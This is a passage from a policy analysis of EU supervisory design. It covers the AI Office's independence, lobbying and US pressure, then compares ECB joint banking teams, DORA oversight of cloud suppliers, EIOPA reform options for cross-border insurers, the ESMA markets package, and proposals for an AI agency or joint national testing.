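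The office's specialists might be lenient towards companies they hope to join, because their contracts last at most six years and they could earn far more in industry. EU staff rules require officials to report new jobs for two years after they leave, and the Commission can forbid a job that conflicts with the EU's interests or attach conditions to it. Stricter limits might deter specialists, whom the office already struggles to hire, and the American evidence does not suggest that the chance of a job in industry makes examiners lenient.

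When staff leave for industry, the more certain harm is the loss of their experience. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced the careers of American bank regulators through their published CVs and found that more of them left for the private sector during booms. AI is booming, so the AI Office may lose staff just when it has the most to supervise.

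### Lobbying over the Code of Practice

Model providers, the companies with the most at stake, had a privileged role in writing the Code of Practice. The AI Act allows the AI Office to invite them to "participate" in drawing up codes, while civil society groups, academics and other companies may "support the process". Nearly a thousand people took part in the drafting, but providers also had separate workshops with the independent experts who led it.

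Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that the workshops gave large technology companies better access than everyone else. The workshops had a practical purpose, since the drafters needed to know which tests a developer could carry out. But a company can exaggerate the limits of what is feasible, and few outsiders can correct it. Laffont and Tirole described this kind of reliance on companies for information.

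In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that a draft of the code had made the assessment of some risks voluntary, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final code requires all signatories with systemic-risk models to assess four named risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control. These signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but they have considerable freedom in deciding which ones they identify.

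Industry did not get everything it wanted. The code still requires detailed justifications and samples from tests, and Meta said the code went beyond the Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral AI and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The Commission refused to delay the rules for general-purpose models, but legislators later postponed those for high-risk systems, officially because the technical standards were not ready. The delay gave companies much of what they had asked for, but the standards were in fact late, so one cannot attribute it to lobbying alone.

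### Threats over technology fines

The United States has objected to European technology rules for years, and it now also targets individuals. In December 2025, soon after the Commission fined X, the US government barred entry to Thierry Breton, who as a commissioner had been one of the main champions of the Digital Services Act.

In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Soares reports that President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The fine was less than a tenth of the maximum Alphabet could face under the AI Act, so a large fine under that Act could provoke a stronger reaction.

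Researchers and civil society groups wrote to the Commission before its new AI powers took effect, urging it to use them "with confidence and resolve". American criticism of the EU's digital rules was already growing at the time. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. She wanted to make the case before the first decisions rather than criticise them afterwards. A Commission official separately told Soares that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

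The Commission also wants American support for a global agreement on AI. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU has renewed its push for one, hoping that the Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress has weakened Trump. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees working with Congress as an opening, and Henna Virkkunen is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Needing American support gives the Commission a reason to be lenient with American companies, but it could equally argue that the summer's break-ins show why a treaty is necessary.

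American pressure has not visibly stopped the AI Office. The Commission plans proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic even though, as Bloomberg notes, the proceedings could worsen relations with the United States. The plan became public a month after the American elections. The Commission may have waited for them, but an ordinary investigation could also have followed this timetable, because the companies answered the latest questions only on 24 November. The size of any fine will be a better test of American influence than the opening of a case.

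National supervision would probably have made this pressure harder to resist. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which has about five million people and collects much of its corporate tax from American multinationals. A tariff threat against the EU affects a much larger economy. But a government that succeeds in intimidating a single EU office weakens supervision in all 27 countries.

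### Who can challenge a lenient supervisor

Court review mainly protects companies from overly harsh decisions. A provider can challenge a fine or an order to withdraw its model, but if the Commission decides to do nothing, a customer usually has no decision to contest. A policyholder has a similar problem when EIOPA chooses not to investigate a national supervisor. Officials therefore know that a harsh decision is more likely to end in court than a lenient one.

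The other safeguards have to make up for this imbalance. The scientific panel is the strongest of them, because the AI Act requires its members to be independent of AI providers and because the AI Office must respond to its formal alerts. An alert would put the office's inaction on record even if no case followed. But the panel depends on the Commission to obtain documents from a company, so it may be unable to show that the office overlooked something.

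The Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, has less influence and can only advise. In November it elected one chair from each side: Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata and Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation. This prevents industry from being the only organised voice.

Whistleblowers can supply facts that neither body has. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation, but many of the engineers who know most about a model work in California, where an EU rule against dismissal is hard to enforce. The public complaints tool has no such limit, though most of its users will know only what a model does, not what its developer found in testing.

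The European Parliament can question Virkkunen, hold hearings and press for a larger budget. It can also dismiss the Commission, but only as a whole and by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, so this threat is too drastic for a dispute over one model. Its members' most useful tool is probably a precise question, such as how many model reports the AI Office has sent back for correction. The office could answer that without revealing any company's secrets.

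## Arrangements between central and national supervision

The EU combines central and national supervision in several ways, which differ in who collects the information, who does the supervisory work and who makes the decision. For example, the ECB supervises large banks in teams that include national staff, so the German banks that moved to ECB supervision in 2014 still meet examiners from BaFin.

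### Joint teams for large banks

The ECB directly supervises about 110 banking groups, which hold more than 80% of the euro area's banking assets. Most qualify because their assets exceed €30 billion. Others qualify because they are very large relative to their national economy or do a lot of business abroad, and the three largest banks in a country normally qualify whatever their size.

Each of these banks has a joint supervisory team, with members from the ECB and from the countries where the bank has subsidiaries or significant branches. The team is led by an ECB official, usually from outside the bank's home country, who serves for a few years. If the invented German insurance group were a bank, officials from Germany, Italy, Ireland and Portugal would supervise it in one team. In the group's insurance college, by contrast, the Italian supervisor may have to ask BaFin for the group ORSA,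 and the Portuguese supervisor can only exchange information.

The team drafts decisions, and the ECB's Supervisory Board votes on them. Representatives of the national supervisors hold most of the Board's seats, as they do on EIOPA's Board. The other members are a chair, a vice-chair and up to four ECB representatives. A decision stands unless the ECB's Governing Council objects within ten working days. Board members may still hesitate to overrule a colleague, but ECB staff lead the preparation of cases and the decisions bind the bank directly, so a reluctant home supervisor cannot block a decision by doing nothing.

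National authorities supervise nearly 2,000 smaller banks under common ECB standards. The ECB can take over the supervision of any of them, and it alone grants and withdraws banking licences. An insurance authority with the same power over licences could have withdrawn NOVIS's licence itself after consulting Národná banka Slovenska (NBS), instead of pressing NBS for 22 months.

Joint teams give host supervisors better information than a college does, and ECB decisions prevent the home supervisor from choosing not to act. However, the ECB depends on national authorities for staff. In 2016 the European Court of Auditors found that it relied heavily on them to staff its inspections. National officials on joint teams still depend on their home authority for pay and promotion. The ECB must also apply national law where the banking rules are in a directive, so it works with about 20 versions of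 some rules.

The size threshold has also led to disputes. L-Bank, a public development bank in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, had assets above €30 billion but argued that supervision by German authorities was sufficient because its business was so safe. It lost in the General Court in 2017 and in the Court of Justice in 2019.

Insurance supervisors could copy the joint teams that the ECB leads in banking supervision, but another body would have to lead them, because the EU treaties do not allow the ECB to supervise insurers.

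### Shared oversight of technology suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets rules for the IT security of financial companies and also covers suppliers that many of them depend on, such as cloud computing companies. EIOPA already oversees the critical suppliers jointly with the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA).

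To find those suppliers, the three authorities collected financial companies' registers of IT contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then assessed how badly each supplier's failure would disrupt the financial sector, and published the list on 18 November 2025. They designated 19 suppliers and have begun to oversee them, according to European Pensions' *EIOPA highlights pension policy work in 2025 annual report*. The 19 include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, so EIOPA and its sister authorities oversee the cloud services of some companies whose AI models the AI Office supervises.

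Each supplier has one of the three authorities as its lead overseer, generally the one responsible for the part of the financial sector that depends most on that supplier. Joint examination teams of EU and national staff support the lead overseer. The three authorities run the work through a single directorate that operates as "one team", according to EBA's *DORA oversight*. About 30 supervisors were due to start annual risk analyses and on-site inspections of the suppliers in 2026, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. That is 1.6 supervisors per supplier, excluding national staff, compared with 2.7 per developer in the AI Office's safety unit.

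Without this scheme, authorities in 27 countries could each question the same cloud company, and a small insurer would have to negotiate its own right to inspect a supplier many times its size. The scheme's weak point is enforcement. The lead overseer can impose daily penalties on a supplier that withholds information, but it can only recommend that the supplier fix a security problem. If the supplier refuses, national authorities can, as a last resort, require financial companies to suspend or stop using the service. An insurer that keeps its claims system on one cloud might need more than a year to move it, so this sanction could hurt the insurer more than the supplier.

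### Joint supervision of cross-border insurers

EIOPA's June 2025 reply to the Commission set out two options for supervising insurers that sell mainly abroad. Under the first, EIOPA and national authorities would jointly supervise insurers that do more than 50% of their business abroad and have no group college. Legislators would need to amend EIOPA's founding regulation beforehand to give it supervisory powers and a way to make such decisions.

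NOVIS, which sold in ten countries besides Slovakia, is the kind of insurer this option is meant for. EIOPA would have had access to its accounts from the start, without needing a dispute with NBS to get involved. But the threshold is based on the foreign share of an insurer's business, regardless of the insurer's size. It would include an insurer with €4 million of premiums at home and €6 million abroad, but not one with €300 million at home and €250 million abroad.

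Joint supervision would also leave out the largest groups, because they have colleges of supervisors. If national insurance supervisors favour large companies, as the German authorities did with banks, joint supervision would not cover the companies where a central supervisor would help most.

An insurer can cross the 50% line from one year to the next. ESMA faces a similar problem with data reporting companies, which collect and publish information about financial trades. Each year it tests whether the companies it supervises still matter enough to the European market for direct supervision, and national authorities supervise the rest. Cyprus Mail's *EU financial markets regulator maintains oversight arrangements* (2026) reports that all ten companies under ESMA remained above the thresholds on 2025 data. A yearly test keeps the division of supervision current, but insurers close to 50%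 could change supervisor often or have a reason to limit foreign sales to avoid EIOPA.

EIOPA's other option would leave national authorities in charge but give its Board of Supervisors stronger tools. The Board could make a recommendation enforceable if a national supervisor ignored it, and could suspend an insurer's cross-border sales where necessary. It could also order members of a collaboration platform to share information. These powers would shorten cases like NOVIS without requiring EIOPA to supervise any insurer day to day. However, the Board would be acting against a company it had never supervised, relying largely on information from the authority it was overruling.

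Most of the Board preferred stronger tools over joint supervision. One suggestion was to agree on coordinated action at EIOPA where national laws differ too much for a single EU measure. Host supervisors would enforce that action, but only after non-binding measures had failed.

### Specialist centres and shared decisions

EIOPA also suggested dividing supervision by subject. An EU-level centre would handle fields in which few authorities have enough specialists, such as AI, digital sales, internal models of natural catastrophes, and the technology supervisors use. It could also cover cyber and travel insurance, which insurers often sell across borders. EIOPA argued that one centre could attract specialists more easily and would save 28 authorities, including EIOPA, from building the same expertise separately.

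If the hail insurer used an internal model, the centre's specialists could check how the model simulates storms while IVASS continued to supervise the rest of the company. A small authority with no modelling expert would benefit even more. But two supervisors would then oversee different parts of the same insurer, and they could disagree. If the centre concluded that the model understates hail losses by 20%, and IVASS thought that the company's reinsurance covers the difference, someone would have to resolve the disagreement. An AI centre would have the same difficulty with a pricing algorithm, which affects both the treatment of customers and the insurer's finances.

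Only a few Board members favoured EU-level responsibility for these fields, and a majority again preferred to improve existing tools. Some wanted EIOPA to give national authorities more expertise in new areas, and some supported a centre of competence for internal models. National supervisors can accept a purely advisory centre more easily because they keep their powers, but they can choose not to use it. EIOPA already offers technical assistance with models, but authorities do not often ask for it.

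EIOPA also asked to join the national supervisors as an equal in joint decisions on group internal models. Those decisions can set precedents for countries that have no seat in the college of supervisors, and EIOPA would represent that wider interest. But EIOPA mediates when a college cannot agree, so it might have to rule on a dispute in which it had already taken a side. It recognised this problem and offered a weaker alternative, under which the supervisors would have to consider its opinion. Most Board members preferred to keep the rules as the Solvency II revision had left them.

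A more modest proposal would centralise only the data. EIOPA would collect figures on insurers and pension funds and give every national supervisor access to them. A host supervisor could then see an insurer's finances without asking the home supervisor, but it would gain no power to act on what it found.

### The insurers' position

Insurers want supervision to stay national. Insurance Europe (2025), the federation of 39 national insurance associations, told the Commission that EIOPA's existing tools are sufficient, though some could work more efficiently. It stressed national supervisors' local knowledge and warned against copying arrangements from other parts of finance. It accepted that cross-border supervision had needed some improvements, but wanted the EU to evaluate the revised Solvency II rules before considering further changes.

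Local knowledge matters less for a company that sells the same savings policy in ten countries. Waiting for an evaluation is reasonable, but it would take years because the new rules do not apply yet and a useful record would have to include several difficult cases. The federation's members have an interest in keeping supervisors they know. But they also bear some of the cost of lax supervision when a competitor fails and the surviving insurers have to pay into a guarantee fund.

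### The 2025 package for financial markets

On 4 December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving part of the supervision of financial markets to ESMA, but the package does not cover insurance. The Commission's *Further development of capital market integration and supervision within the Union* (2025) calls securities markets the most urgent priority and says that other sectors "may require further reforms" to strengthen authorities such as EIOPA.

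The table compares three versions of the transfer. Regulation Tomorrow summarises the Commission's proposal, and *Examining the June 2026 Rapporteur reports on MISP* (Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt, 2026) analyses two draft reports by members of the European Parliament. The last column gives the position finance ministers agreed on 9 October 2026, as described in The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment*. Central counterparties stand between the buyer and seller in a trade in case one of them fails to pay, and securities depositories hold and transfer shares and bonds.

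| Companies moving to ESMA | Commission | Draft reports in Parliament | Finance ministers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central counterparties | Significant ones | All | The most significant |
| Securities depositories | Significant ones | All 32 | The most significant |
| Trading venues | Significant ones and those of pan-European operators | Market surveillance also moves, after three years | The most significant cross-border ones; pan-European operators by choice |
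| Crypto-asset service providers | All authorised ones | Significant ones | Only the most significant cross-border ones at first |

The draft reports would also put the largest asset managers under ESMA.

The part of the package most relevant to insurance concerns ESMA's power over national supervisors. The Commission's proposal would let ESMA start binding mediation on its own initiative and suspend a company's right to sell across borders after a serious infringement of EU law. EIOPA will have neither power in January 2027. With both powers, EIOPA could have tried to stop NOVIS's foreign sales without waiting for a host supervisor to ask for help.

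The Commission also wants a new executive board of independent members to decide on the companies that ESMA supervises directly, though national supervisors could object. This would separate those decisions from the national authorities' interests better than EIOPA's structure does. The ministers accepted an executive board, with a chair and five independent members, but kept the national supervisors' board as ESMA's main body for regulation, strategy and the budget. According to Eunews' *Financial markets* (2026), the independent members would only make recommendations on disputes between authorities and breaches of EU law, so national supervisors would still vote on each other's failures.

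Eunews lists twelve countries that sought safeguards for national supervision, including Italy, Austria and Sweden. Financial services commissioner Maria Luís Albuquerque said the Commission "deeply regrets" the compromise, and ECB President Christine Lagarde shared its concerns about governance and scope. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, is among the companies expected to be exempt, according to *ΕΕ*, a Greek report from Reporter.gr that draws on Bloomberg. Governments that negotiate the definition of a significant company can keep their own largest companies under national supervision.

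Negotiations between Parliament and the ministers can start only when Parliament has a position. Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt (2026), in *MISP moves into political negotiation*, count 1,918 amendments on top of the draft reports. They report that governments have also discussed colleges and joint supervisory teams for securities depositories as alternatives to a full transfer. Parliament's economic committee planned to vote on 1 December 2026. The Commission was aiming for a final agreement by the end of the year, but that now looks very unlikely. The lower houses of the Czech and Italian parliaments have formally objected that the package breaches the principle of subsidiarity, which reserves for member states what they can do well enough themselves.

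Governments are resisting the transfer of supervision of clearing and settlement to the EU level, even though these activities depend much less on local law than motor or health insurance does. A similar transfer for large insurers is therefore unlikely in the next few years.

### An independent agency for AI

In June 2023, while negotiating the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed an AI office that would have been an independent EU body with its own legal personality. Its management board would have included representatives of each national AI authority, the Commission and several other EU bodies. The office would have monitored the most general models and coordinated joint investigations, but national authorities would have kept most enforcement powers. It would have been more like EIOPA than like today's AI Office, and would probably have had the same trouble as EIOPA with reluctant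 national authorities.

A stronger agency could have the AI Office's current powers and an independent executive board like the one proposed for ESMA. The case law that limits agencies' discretion leaves some room for this. In 2014 the Court of Justice upheld ESMA's power to ban short selling (betting that a share's price will fall) because legislators had defined the power precisely and courts could review its use. But legislators would find it much harder to define in advance when a developer has done enough about the risks of a new model.

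A new agency would do little to improve recruitment, because EU agencies generally follow the same staff rules as the Commission. It would also need a new law, and moving the staff and open cases could slow enforcement for a year or more. A less disruptive reform would keep the AI Office in the Commission but require it to publish its experts' recommendation whenever the commissioners decide otherwise. This would expose political interference but not prevent it.

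### National institutes and joint tests

Some member states have their own AI bodies. France launched INESIA, an institute for AI evaluation and security, in early 2025 by linking existing public bodies, and Spain has a supervisory agency, AESIA. These national bodies cannot enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, because only the Commission has that power. But the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and designate testing facilities to support national authorities.

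A national institute could take a larger role by leading the testing for one type of risk, such as cyberattacks, and reporting to the AI Office. The office could then use specialists who would rather live in Paris or Madrid than in Brussels and might not want a short EU contract. However, institutes in several countries would compete for the same few people. A French institute that tested Mistral's models, or those of its American competitors, would also have the kind of national interest that a central office was meant to avoid. Each additional institute with access to a model's weights would be another place from which someone could steal them.

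Joint evaluation teams would leave more control with the Commission. An AI Office official would lead the team, national institutes would lend specialists, and the Commission would make the decision. The ECB supervises large banks in much the same way. Government institutes have some practice in working together. In 2025 the Commission joined institutes from countries including France, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom in an exercise on testing AI agents. The exercise was meant to improve testing methods and did not judge whether any company complied with the law.

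A joint team would ease the AI Office's staff shortage without dividing responsibility. But the institute that lent the specialists could recall them when it needed them, and a team that agrees on one set of tests can miss a flaw as easily as a single supervisor can.

Separate evaluations would protect better against a shared mistake. Suppose the AI Office is the single supervisor in the earlier invented example and a national institute independently tests the same model, each with a 0.6 chance of spotting a flaw. The chance that at least one of them spots it would be 0.84. The AI Office would still decide alone and act in 90% of those cases, so the chance of a correction would rise from 0.54 to about 0.76. The gain would be smaller if both used the same tests or relied on the same account from the developer. Two evaluations would also need about twice as many specialists.
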